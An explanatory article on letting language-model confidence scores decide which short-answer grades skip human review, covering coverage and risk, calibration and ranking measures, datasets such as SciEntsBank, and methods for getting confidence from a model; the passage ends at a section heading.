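# Using language-model confidence to decide which short-answer grades need no human review

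## What does it mean to let a confidence score decide which answers a machine grades alone?

Short-answer grading means scoring free-text answers, from a phrase to a few sentences long, against a rubric or a model answer. Each question has a definite answer in its subject, such as why a bulb in a circuit stays lit or how to find out which of two minerals is harder. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) notes that such answers give richer evidence of understanding than multiple choice. But somebody has to read every one, and programs have done part of this work for more than twenty years. Earlier programs needed hand-built features or graded answers to learn from. A large language model (LLM), the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can grade answers to a new question without either.

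LLM graders get many grades wrong. A school that wants to use one can ask for a confidence score with each grade, accept the high-confidence grades and have people mark the rest. Whether that is wise depends mostly on how well the confidence score separates correct grades from incorrect ones.

### How a model grades an answer

A rubric lists what an answer must contain to earn marks. Some tests supply a sample answer instead, and the grader judges whether the student has said the same thing. A machine's grade counts as right when it matches the human grade, which is called the reference grade.

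Matching words is a poor way to grade short answers. In *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013) give the example of a pupil explaining how to separate salt from water. The reference answer was that the water evaporated; the pupil wrote that it dried up, which is also correct. Students also leave out details already given in the question, and a wrong answer can use all the right terms but reverse the relation between them.

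An LLM grader receives the material as text, with instructions. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), the prompt contains the question, the student's answer and one rubric item, and the model returns a short structured record with a yes or no verdict. For one of the confidence measures the paper compares, the model also rates how sure it is from 1 to 10. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026), models gave each answer five marks from 0 to 4, on criteria such as whether it names the right concepts and relates them correctly. An average of 3.0 or more counted as a correct answer.

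### One answer, from grade to decision

In an invented example, a science test asks why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden spoon from the same drawer. The rubric item requires the student to state that metal draws heat from the hand faster than wood does. One student writes, "They're the same temperature really, the metal just pulls the warmth out of your fingers quicker."

The school's software sends the question, the rubric item and the answer to the LLM, which returns "yes" with a confidence of 9. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues convert such numbers to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting one and dividing by nine, so the 9 becomes 0.89. That is above the school's threshold of 0.85, so the software records the mark and no teacher reads the answer. Had the LLM returned an 8, the rescaled score would have been 0.78. The software would then have sent the answer to a teacher, whose grade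 would have counted even if it differed from the LLM's.

This rule is a confidence gate. Its score measures confidence in the grade, not the quality of the answer. A student who writes "I don't know" may get a "no" with a confidence of 10, and that grade passes the gate as easily as a confident "yes". A score of 0.89 can't be read as an 89% chance of being right until somebody has compared a batch of such grades with reference grades. Because the model has only ten possible replies, every threshold between 0.78 and 0.89 produces the same decisions. Instead of a number stated by the model, a gate can use agreement between repeated runs or the model's internal probabilities.

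### Classifiers that may decline to answer

Selective prediction, or classification with a reject option, is much older than language models. It covers any system that may decline a case instead of giving an answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace it to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. The 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gives an optimal rule for declining. The system calculates the probability of each possible class and declines if the largest falls below a threshold.

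The threshold for accepting a machine's grade depends on how bad a wrong grade is compared with a human review. Suppose a review counts as a loss of *r* and a wrong grade as a loss of *e*, and let *p* be the probability that the machine's grade is right. Accepting the grade has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *e*. Sending it to a person has a loss of *r*, if the person makes no mistakes. Accepting is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1 − *r*/*e*. A school that considers a wrong grade twenty times as bad as a review should accept only grades with at least a 95% chance of being right.

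Few schools could assign a cost to a wrong grade, but they can more easily say what error rate they would tolerate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts the cost-based formulation with one that uses such a limit, in which the system accepts as many cases as possible while keeping the error rate among them at or below a target. El-Yaniv and Wiener give the example of a system that handles as many cases as it can with an error rate of at most 2%. Thresholds on short-answer graders, in use since at least 2022, mostly follow this pattern.

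Two quantities describe what any such system does. El-Yaniv and Wiener treat it as a pair of functions, a classifier *f* that gives the answer and a selection function *g* that equals 1 when the system accepts a case and 0 when it declines. Coverage is the average of *g*. Risk is the average loss on the accepted cases alone. For a batch of grades, with each error counting equally, the definitions reduce to two fractions:

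- coverage = accepted grades ÷ all grades
- risk = wrong accepted grades ÷ accepted grades

Suppose an LLM grader marks 1,000 answers and gets 750 right. At a high threshold the gate accepts 400 grades, of which 20 are wrong, so coverage is 40% and risk is 5%. At a lower threshold it accepts 700, of which 84 are wrong. Coverage has risen to 70% and risk to 12%. With no threshold at all, coverage is 100% and risk is 25%. (The numbers are invented, and rosier than most real graders manage.)

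Risk rises in this example because the 300 grades added by the lower threshold are wrong 21% of the time, far more often than the 400 already accepted. A useful confidence score ranks the doubtful grades lowest, so each extension of coverage adds grades that are more likely to be wrong. If the score were unrelated to correctness, risk would stay at about 25% at any threshold, and raising the threshold would only make more work for teachers. If a model is most confident when it makes a particular type of mistake, raising the threshold can even increase risk. Risk usually rises with coverage, but this is worth checking each time.

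Risk, the share of wrong marks among the answers the machine grades alone, is also easy to confuse with the share of wrong marks in the whole exam. With 1,000 answers, 40% coverage and 5% risk, the machine grades 400 answers alone and gets 20 wrong. If the teachers grade the other 600 perfectly, 2% of all final marks are wrong. That lower figure may reassure an exam board, but a student whose answer was graded by the machine alone still faces a 5% risk of a wrong mark on it.

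The theory offers limited help in setting the threshold. Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are known exactly, but an LLM's confidence score is at best an estimate of them. El-Yaniv and Wiener drop that assumption but require noise-free labels, meaning that a perfect classifier exists within the set under consideration. When no errors are allowed, they prove that the best strategy is to decline whenever any two classifiers that fit the training data disagree. This differs from applying a threshold to a soft score, which they call the commonly used heuristic. They also construct a case in which guaranteeing zero errors forces the system to decline everything. Student answers with debatable reference grades fit neither set of assumptions, so a school has to test its threshold on real graded answers.

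### Acting alone and giving advice

A confidence score can also be shown to a teacher beside a proposed grade, with the teacher deciding every case. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), the model proposes scores and feedback, the system flags uncertain cases, and the instructor remains responsible for the final grade. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) instead accepts confident grades without review, sends the others to teachers, and uses the teachers' corrections for further training.

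When the confidence score acts as a gate, a wrong grade that passes it reaches the student unreviewed, and only an appeal or a later audit can catch it. When the score is advisory, a person has a chance to catch every error but still has to open every answer, so coverage, in the sense used here, is zero. The distinction can blur in practice. A teacher with 200 scripts left who clicks "accept" on everything marked 0.9 or above is using the score as a gate, with a threshold that nobody chose or tested.

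Zhao and Li recommend using LLM scores for feedback, review and triage, but not for final high-stakes decisions. However, if nobody reads the answers that triage ranks as the lowest priority, the machine's grades for those answers are final.

### The graded answers behind most of the evidence

Three public datasets recur in this research: SciEntsBank, Beetle and RiceChem.

SciEntsBank comes from science tests that pupils in grades 3 to 6 took in schools across North America. Annotators had already split each reference answer into small facets, roughly two key terms and the relation between them, and marked whether the pupil understood each facet, contradicted it or left it out. In *Towards Effective Tutorial Feedback for Explanation Questions*, Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew (2012) wrote rules to turn those marks into one label per answer. Any contradicted facet made the answer "contradictory".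 Otherwise, an answer with every expected facet was "correct", one with only some was "partially correct incomplete", and one with none was "irrelevant". A manual check of this last group picked out the "non-domain" answers, such as "I don't know".

Beetle contains answers that 73 undergraduate volunteers typed into a tutoring program on basic electricity and electronics. The dataset uses the same five labels. In both datasets, researchers who want a yes-or-no task keep "correct" and merge the other four labels into "incorrect".

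*Automated Long Answer Grading with RiceChem Dataset* (Sonkar, Ni and colleagues, 2024) introduced RiceChem, a dataset from a college chemistry course. Its answers average about 120 words, so it is not strictly a short-answer dataset, but it is relevant here because teaching assistants marked each rubric item separately as true or false. For one question, students had to explain the energies needed to remove successive electrons from silicon. The rubric for that question has eight items, one of which is that the fifth electron comes from a shell with a smaller radius.

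| Dataset | Students and subject | Questions | Human labels | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciEntsBank | Grades 3–6, 15 areas of science | 197 | 10,804, one per answer | 13 words |
| Beetle | Undergraduates, electricity and electronics | 56 | About 3,000 to 5,200, one per answer | 10 words |
| RiceChem | College students, chemistry | 4, with 27 rubric items | 8,392, on 1,264 answers | 120 words |

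The 2013 paper puts Beetle at approximately 3,000 answers, but the counts in its table of labels add up to 5,199. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used 3,559.

For RiceChem, the unit matters more than the total, because a gate that works item by item is applied several times to each answer. If every accepted item had a 5% risk of error and the errors were independent, an answer with eight accepted items would be graded without a mistake only about 66% of the time.

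The two short-answer sets also exclude some kinds of questions that a real exam can include. Their makers removed questions that relied on charts and questions with several unrelated right answers. From SciEntsBank, they also removed any question where more than 80% of the answers had the same label. A school cannot drop these questions, and a machine may well save the most reading on those where most answers have the same label.

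### How often the machines are right

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues ran seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on all three datasets. On average, the four larger models matched the reference grade on about 78% of SciEntsBank answers, 74% of RiceChem items and 73% of Beetle answers, while the three smaller ones matched it on 75%, 72% and 70%. Cong and colleagues got 70.4% with one of those smaller models on SciEntsBank answers from science topics held out as a test set. Even at the best of these rates, accepting every grade would leave more than one in five wrong.

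Even that slightly overstates how well the graders do. About 59% of SciEntsBank answers carry a label other than "correct", so a program that marked every answer incorrect would agree with the reference grade 59% of the time. The same program would score about 58% on Beetle, and one that marked everything true would score 58% on RiceChem.

Zhao and Li report that GPT, DeepSeek and Qianwen models matched between 83% and 85% of the reference grades on 996 SciEntsBank answers, but the same check makes this higher figure less impressive. Their error counts imply that only about 250 of the answers were correct, so marking every answer wrong would have matched about 75% of the grades. Still, the result shows that models can exceed 80% agreement. The open-weight models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

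The errors are concentrated in certain answers. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models assign one of the five labels to each answer in SciEntsBank and Beetle. They then estimated how hard each answer was to grade and sorted the answers into five bands. In the hardest band of SciEntsBank, Gemma-3-12B, the most robust of the models they compared in detail, graded 16.6% of answers correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B graded 2.1% correctly. Accuracy is this low partly because the difficulty estimates come from the same models' mistakes. But when the researchers estimated difficulty separately from two random halves of the models, the results correlated at about 0.79, so different models do tend to misgrade the same answers.

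That concentration makes a gate worth trying, and the study proposes sending the hard answers to people. Those answers are difficult to identify in advance. They tended to be further in meaning from the model answer and less like other students' answers, but no single text feature correlated with difficulty more strongly than about 0.3.

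## How is the quality of a confidence score measured?

Researchers judge confidence scores on two properties that are easy to confuse, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines perfect calibration to mean that, at every confidence level *t*, the share of grades that are right is also *t*. For example, 80% of grades given a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right grades above wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a score can discriminate well even if its values look nothing like probabilities.

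A gate depends mainly on discrimination, because it only compares each score with a threshold. Calibration helps a school choose that threshold. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, the school could accept every grade with a confidence of 0.95 or above and expect at most 5% of them to be wrong.

### Ten grades and their thresholds

The table lists ten invented grades from most to least confident. In each row, the last two columns show what happens if the gate accepts that grade and every grade above it.

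| Confidence | Machine's grade | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.93 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.88 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.85 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 0.80 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.75 | right | 90% | 22.2% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

The grader is right on 70% of the answers, while its mean confidence is 0.862, so it is overconfident on average.

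Coverage at fixed risk is the measure closest to what a school wants to know:

- coverage at risk *ρ* = the largest coverage, over all thresholds, with risk ≤ *ρ*

With a target of 10%, the best threshold is 0.95 and coverage is 30%. With a target of 15%, the threshold can drop to 0.85 and coverage is 70%.

Raising the threshold can increase risk. Risk is 14.3% at a threshold of 0.85, then rises to 16.7% at 0.88, 20% at 0.90 and 25% at 0.93, because each step removes a right grade but keeps the wrong one, which has a confidence of 0.93. Risk drops to zero only at 0.95. A school that raised its threshold from 0.85 to 0.93 as a precaution would have more grades to review and a higher error rate among the rest.

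*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) treats this irregularity as a general feature of classifiers that may decline a case, so it isn't limited to small batches. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that a threshold can meet a target by chance while stricter ones fail, and proposes accepting a threshold only if every stricter one also passes. Under that rule, the ten grades would give 30% coverage at the 15% target instead of 70%. Ten grades are too few to tell which figure is closer to the truth, and dealing with this kind of sampling error is a large part of setting a threshold in practice.

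Tied scores cause a different problem, because a gate must accept or decline all grades with the same confidence together. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues ran each grading five times and used agreement as the score, all five runs agreed in 89.5% of cases. The strictest gate on that score accepts all of those grades, so if their risk is above the target, coverage at that target is zero.

### Calibration error and its bins

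Researchers measure calibration by sorting the grades into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's accuracy with its mean confidence. With ten bins of equal width, and any score on a boundary placed in the lower bin, the ten grades fall into four bins.

| Confidence bin | Grades | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 1 | 0.600 | 0% | 0.600 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 2 | 0.775 | 50% | 0.275 |
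| 0.8–0.9 | 3 | 0.877 | 100% | 0.123 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 4 | 0.960 | 75% | 0.210 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of grades in each bin. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap. If bin *k* holds *n*ₖ of the *n* grades, with accuracy *a*ₖ and mean confidence *m*ₖ, then:

- ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ ÷ *n*) × |*a*ₖ − *m*ₖ|
- MCE = maxₖ |*a*ₖ − *m*ₖ|

Here ECE is 0.236 and MCE is 0.600. The MCE depends on a single grade, which illustrates a weakness of the measure, since a nearly empty bin can determine its value. MCE is useful for revealing a range of confidence scores with poor calibration that the average hides. Of the five scores that Cong and colleagues compared, the one based on agreement between repeated runs had the lowest ECE, 0.029, but also the highest MCE, 0.279.

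ECE depends on the bins as well as on the grader, so the same ten grades and confidences can give different values. Three of the confidences (0.60, 0.80 and 0.90) are exactly on a bin boundary, and moving them to the upper bin changes ECE from 0.236 to 0.212. With all ten grades in a single bin, ECE is 0.162, because underconfidence in the right grades given 0.75 or 0.85 partly cancels overconfidence in the wrong ones given 0.80 or 0.93. With one bin per grade, nothing cancels and ECE is 0.304.

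Larger samples reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that using too few bins can underestimate the calibration error, while adding bins makes the accuracy estimate for each bin noisier. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that gives the least biased estimate grows with the sample size.

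The placement of bins matters most when confidence scores cluster around a few values, as they do when a language model states its own confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 on quiz and mathematics questions. Each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. For Llama 4 Maverick, ECE on a multiple-choice test was 0.115 with equal-width bins and 0.078 with bins holding equal numbers of answers. Raikote and colleagues treat an ECE below 0.1 as acceptable in practice, so the same replies would fail with the first set of bins and pass with the second.

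ECE comparisons are more reliable when they use the same bins. In Dai and Wang's tests, three confidence scales ranked in the same order by ECE whether 10, 15 or 20 bins were used. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a classifier trained to estimate how accuracy varies with confidence, which means choosing a classifier instead of choosing bins.

### Measuring the ranking

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a gate, that curve plots the share of right grades accepted against the share of wrong grades accepted as the threshold moves. The area has a simpler reading, which Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, put in terms of uncertainty: it is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong grade has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. In terms of confidence:

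- AUROC = (pairs in which the right grade has the higher confidence + half the tied pairs) ÷ (right grades × wrong grades)

Pairing each of the seven right grades with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The wrong grade at 0.93 has lower confidence than three of the right grades, the one at 0.80 has lower confidence than six, and the one at 0.60 has lower confidence than all seven. The right grade therefore has the higher confidence in 16 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 16/21, or about 0.76. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

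A confidence score can refer to the machine's grade or to the student's answer, so published values may not be comparable. Cong and colleagues convert every score into confidence that the student's answer is correct, so a machine grade of "incorrect" with 0.95 confidence becomes 0.05. This conversion can make a score look far more useful for deciding which grades need review than it is. For example, a grader might be right on 90% of correct answers and 90% of incorrect ones, and always report a confidence of 0.8. Because the score never varies, its AUROC for separating right grades from wrong ones is 0.5. After the conversion, every answer gets 0.8 or 0.2, and the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect student answers is 0.9.

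AUROC also treats all wrong grades alike, although giving a 3 instead of a 4 is a smaller error than giving a 0. For marks on a scale, Li and colleagues add the C-index, which compares pairs of answers and measures how often the answer with the larger grading error has the higher uncertainty.

### When calibration and discrimination disagree

Suppose a grader is right 75% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.75 on every answer. Its calibration is perfect and its ECE is zero. But any threshold up to 0.75 accepts every grade, with a risk of 25%, and any higher threshold accepts none, so no threshold can bring the risk down to 10%. The score matches the grader's overall accuracy but doesn't show which grades are more likely to be wrong.

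Conversely, a grader can be badly overconfident even though its scores separate right grades from wrong ones. If it had reported 0.99 for each of the seven right grades among the same ten and 0.97 for each of the three wrong ones, its mean confidence would be 0.984 against an accuracy of 70%. A threshold of 0.98 would still accept every right grade and no wrong one.

The Brier score is a third measure, often reported beside ECE. It needs no bins. With *c*ᵢ as the confidence in grade *i*, and *y*ᵢ equal to 1 if the grade is right and 0 if it is wrong:

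- Brier score = (1 ÷ *n*) × Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. For the original ten grades it is 0.198, most of which comes from the three wrong grades. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the Brier score mixes calibration with ranking, when only ranking helps a system decide what to decline. The table shows how far this can mislead, using three different sets of confidences for the same ten grades, seven right and three wrong.

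| Confidences | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Coverage at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 0.236 | 0.198 | 0.76 | 30% |
| 0.70 for every grade | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.99 if right, 0.97 if wrong | 0.284 | 0.282 | 1.00 | 70% |

The scores in the last row have the worst ECE and Brier score, but they are the best for deciding which grades can skip human review. Someone choosing by ECE would pick the constant 0.70, which can't let any grades skip review at this target.

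Even with a perfect ranking, the grader's overall accuracy limits coverage, and Rabanser and Papernot derive that limit. A perfect ranking lets the gate accept every right grade before any wrong one. If the grader's accuracy is *a*, the largest possible coverage at risk *ρ* is *a* ÷ (1 − *ρ*), up to a maximum of 100%. For example, a grader that is right 75% of the time can reach at most about 79% coverage at 5% risk.

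Recalibration does little to bring a gate closer to that ceiling. If an adjustment turns every 0.99 into 0.85 and every 0.97 into 0.70 but keeps the scores in order, the threshold has to change, but the most confident 30% of grades are still the same ones. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on image classifiers. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, improved ECE but left the distance from a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which reorders the cases, reduced that distance the most.

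Temperature scaling can slightly change the order of answers ranked by confidence when there are more than two possible grades. Methods that replace a range of scores with one value create ties, which can make a gate worse.

### What a single summary figure leaves out

AUROC is better than ECE for comparing candidate scores for a gate, but it doesn't determine coverage because, as Traub and colleagues note, it doesn't reflect the grader's accuracy. If a grader is right 95% of the time but its confidence scores are random, its AUROC is 0.5, yet a school with a 5% error target could accept all of the grader's grades.

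AUROC also averages over the whole ranking, while a strict gate uses only the top. Suppose the three wrong grades had been sixth, seventh and ninth in the list of ten instead of fourth, eighth and tenth. AUROC would still be 16/21, but coverage at 10% risk would rise from 30% to 50%, and coverage at 15% risk would fall from 70% to 50%. With real graders, too, a higher AUROC can accompany lower coverage. For the larger models that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues ran on SciEntsBank, scores taken from the model's internal probabilities had a slightly higher average AUROC than self-reported scores (0.657 against 0.639) but lower coverage at 10% risk (20% against 31%).

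The accuracy–rejection curve keeps the detail that AUROC averages away. It plots the accuracy of the accepted grades against the share sent to people, as the gate declines more and more of the least confident grades:

- rejection rate = 1 − coverage
- accuracy of accepted grades = 1 − risk

For the ten grades, accuracy is 70% with no rejections. It rises to 85.7% when people grade three of the answers, falls to 75% when they grade six, and reaches 100% when they grade seven. A school can find its target accuracy on the curve and read off how many answers people would have to grade. Some papers, such as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, plot risk against coverage instead, which contains the same information.

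Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which for these ten grades is about 0.85 if one averages the accuracy at the ten possible coverages. Traub and colleagues argue that this area gives too much weight to confident mistakes. The wrong grade in fourth place lowers the area about eleven times as much as the one in tenth place. They propose dividing the number of wrong accepted grades by the number of all grades instead of by the number of accepted grades, which reduces the ratio to seven. They object to using the area to compare methods across all thresholds, but accept risk at a chosen threshold as a sensible measure for a system in use. A school with one reliability target can ignore the area and look at the curve near that target.

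### Accuracy and kappa on accepted answers

So far a grade has been either right or wrong. On a scale of 0 to 4 marks, most users would also care how far off a wrong grade is, and many studies of automated marking therefore set their reliability target in quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) gives the standard formula:

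- QWK = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ) ÷ (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ), where *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² ÷ (*N* − 1)²

*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of answers that the human gave mark *i* and the machine gave mark *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated but each kept its own distribution, and *N* is the number of possible marks. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Raikote and colleagues treat 0.80 as expert level.

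The chance correction is a problem when a gate is used, because the gate accepts some kinds of answers more readily than others. The mix of grades among accepted answers therefore differs from the mix in the whole batch, which changes the level of agreement expected by chance.

Suppose an LLM grades 400 answers, half of them correct, and matches the human on 80% of each half. With only two possible grades, QWK is 0.60. A confidence gate then accepts 100 answers, 92 of which the human marked incorrect, perhaps because the LLM is most confident about blank or clearly wrong answers. The LLM matches the human on 88 of those 92 and on 4 of the other 8. Accuracy rises from 80% to 92%, but QWK falls to 0.46. Random grades in the same proportions would match the human on 85% of the accepted answers, compared with 50% of the full batch, so the LLM has much less room to improve on chance agreement.

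Selection can also raise QWK. If human and machine give the same average mark, QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared difference between their marks to the sum of the two variances. With a mean squared difference of 0.5, QWK is 0.75 if each set of marks has a variance of 1. If the gate accepts mostly zeros and full marks, so that each variance is 3, QWK rises to 0.92. A school with a QWK target of 0.80 would fail the first batch and pass the second, even though the machine's marks are no closer to the human's in the second.

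Exact agreement is not a safe substitute because uneven score distributions can skew it, as they do in the 92% above. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) calls it the less reliable statistic for this reason. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) notes that QWK can be misleadingly high or low when scores are highly skewed, so it also reports how often two markers' scores are within one point of each other.

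QWK and exact matches can move in opposite directions even without a gate. After a round of retraining, the QWK of Raikote and colleagues' grader rose slightly, from 0.705 to 0.719, on data-mining questions it had seen before, while its exact matches fell from 41.6% to 30.3%. On the answers their gate accepted, QWK was 0.882 and the mean error was 0.70 marks, compared with 0.535 and 2.17 marks on those it declined. The mean error isn't corrected for chance, so its agreement with QWK is some evidence that the gate accepted more accurate grades and not just a wider spread of marks. It isn't conclusive, because the exam mixed questions worth 5, 8 and 10 marks, and errors tend to be smaller on shorter scales.

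## How is a confidence score obtained from a language model?

An LLM grader returns its grade as text, which alone doesn't show how likely the grade is to be right. To estimate this, software can ask the model for a numerical confidence score, read the probability the model gave the grade, grade the answer several times and count how often the grades agree, or compare the reasons the model writes each time.

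An invented example can show how each method works. Suppose the question about the metal spoon is now worth two marks, one for saying that metal conducts heat better than wood and one for saying that heat leaves the hand. A student writes, "Metal is a better conductor, so the cold gets into your hand faster." A teacher gives this one mark, because the student says that cold enters the hand, not that heat leaves it. The LLM gives it two, so a useful confidence score for that grade would be low.

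### Asking the model for a number

The prompt asks the model for a grade and a confidence from 1 to 10. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues convert the confidence *c* to a scale from 0 to 1 using (*c* − 1) ÷ 9, so a reply of 8 becomes 0.78. The method needs only one call to the model and a few extra words of output, and it works with any model that returns text. Cong and colleagues skip the conversion by asking for a probability between 0 and 1. The conversion is only a convention, since it turns a reply of 1 into 0 even though a yes-or-no grader guessing at random would be right about half the time. Low replies are rare, however. When Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues pooled stated confidence with scores from internal probabilities, 86% of the values were above 0.8 and only 0.62% were below 0.2.

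A confidence score that the model states in its answer could in principle reflect any doubt that arose during grading, including doubt about an ambiguous rubric. But the model generates that number like any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often people are right when they express it. This is a good reason to test the stated scores, but it doesn't show that they are uninformative.

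Early results were mixed. According to Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that language models "mostly know what they know", and Tian and colleagues (2023) found that chatbots trained on human feedback often state confidence that is better calibrated than their internal probabilities. According to Li and colleagues, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence helped predict failures but that models, much like people, were overconfident.

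Those findings mostly predate reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that such models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts on every measure in 33 of 36 settings. The advantage held even on knowledge questions where both kinds were about equally accurate. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found the same advantage on reasoning tasks but a less consistent one on factual questions, where small reasoning models trained on other models' worked answers were often worse calibrated than non-reasoning models.

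*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), however, found that reasoning models' calibration error was high wherever their accuracy was low. This happens when confidence barely changes with difficulty. For example, a model that reports 0.9 confidence on every question has a calibration error of 0.05 on a test where it is right 85% of the time, and 0.4 on one where it is right 50% of the time. The studies' results are compatible, since reasoning models can be better calibrated than their predecessors and still be badly overconfident on hard questions. All three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier.

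Reasoning has no consistent effect on calibration in grading. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues ran two versions of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The reasoning version had a lower ECE on RiceChem (0.142 against 0.197) but a higher one on SciEntsBank (0.161 against 0.126) and Beetle (0.198 against 0.132). With GPT-OSS-120B, changing the amount of reasoning moved ECE by less than 0.01.

### Reading the probability of the grade

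A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. Suppose that, at the point where the mark belongs, the model gives 0.56 to "2", 0.16 to "1" and 0.08 to "0". The other 0.20 goes to tokens that are not permitted marks, such as a space or a quotation mark. Dividing by the total for the permitted marks gives:

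- label probability = *p*(grade written) ÷ Σ *p*(permitted grades) = 0.56 ÷ 0.80 = 0.70

Cong and colleagues normalize in this way. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues add up the probabilities of variants of the same verdict, such as "Yes" and "yes", but don't divide by the total, so their method would give 0.56 here. A threshold tuned on normalized scores may therefore fail on unnormalized ones, and vice versa.

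Some grades take several tokens. For every permitted grade, Raikote and colleagues have the model score a complete record containing the grade and the maximum mark. They add the log-probabilities of the tokens in each record and normalize the results. A ten-mark question has eleven permitted grades, so the model has to score eleven records, but not generate them. By comparison, reading the probability of a grade the model has already written needs no extra call.

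Label probability measures how likely the model was to write the grade it chose rather than another, and it can take many more values than a 1-to-10 scale. It can't reveal an answer that the model confidently misinterprets. If the model wrongly treats "cold gets into your hand" as a harmless figure of speech, it will give the second mark with high probability.

Written reasoning can also make the score nearly useless. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B checked factual claims against evidence, writing its reasoning and then choosing one of four verdicts in the same record. The probability of the chosen verdict was at least 0.99998 in all 279 responses, because the reasoning had already settled the verdict and the final token only copied it. In 57 of these responses, the model decided for or against a claim whose evidence the dataset labeled as conflicting, and "conflicting" was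 never among the twenty most probable tokens.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured a milder form of the same effect when GPT-4o scored texts from 1 to 9. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation of the model's score distribution was 0.103 when it scored immediately and 0.039 when it wrote a brief explanation first.

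One remedy is to read the probability before the model reasons, but it may then describe a different judgment from the final grade. Cong and colleagues calculate label probability without reasoning tokens. They attribute its poor calibration to the model having already committed to a decision, so that the number reflects "decoding determinism rather than true classification uncertainty". If the model reasoned before giving its actual grade, the poor calibration may also be partly because the probability came from a judgment made without that reasoning.

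The model may also begin with something other than its verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied models that choose the better of two responses. Three Qwen3 models began with something else on 12% to 49% of pairs, while Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini did so on under 3%. When the researchers still read a verdict from the first token in these cases, swapping the order of the responses reversed the verdict 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when they let the model finish writing. A grader that sees one answer at a time has no pair to swap, but its first-token probabilities could be just as arbitrary. Checking how often it begins with a permitted grade requires no human marks.

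With an open-weight model, software can also compute a confidence score from the model's internal activations. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, trained a small classifier on these activations to predict whether a model's solutions to mathematics problems were right. When only 5% of the solutions could be reviewed, choosing them with the classifier caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than choosing them with the model's yes-or-no token probability. Training the classifier required solutions already marked right or wrong, and it ranked errors less well on a dataset it was not trained on.

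### Which services provide token probabilities

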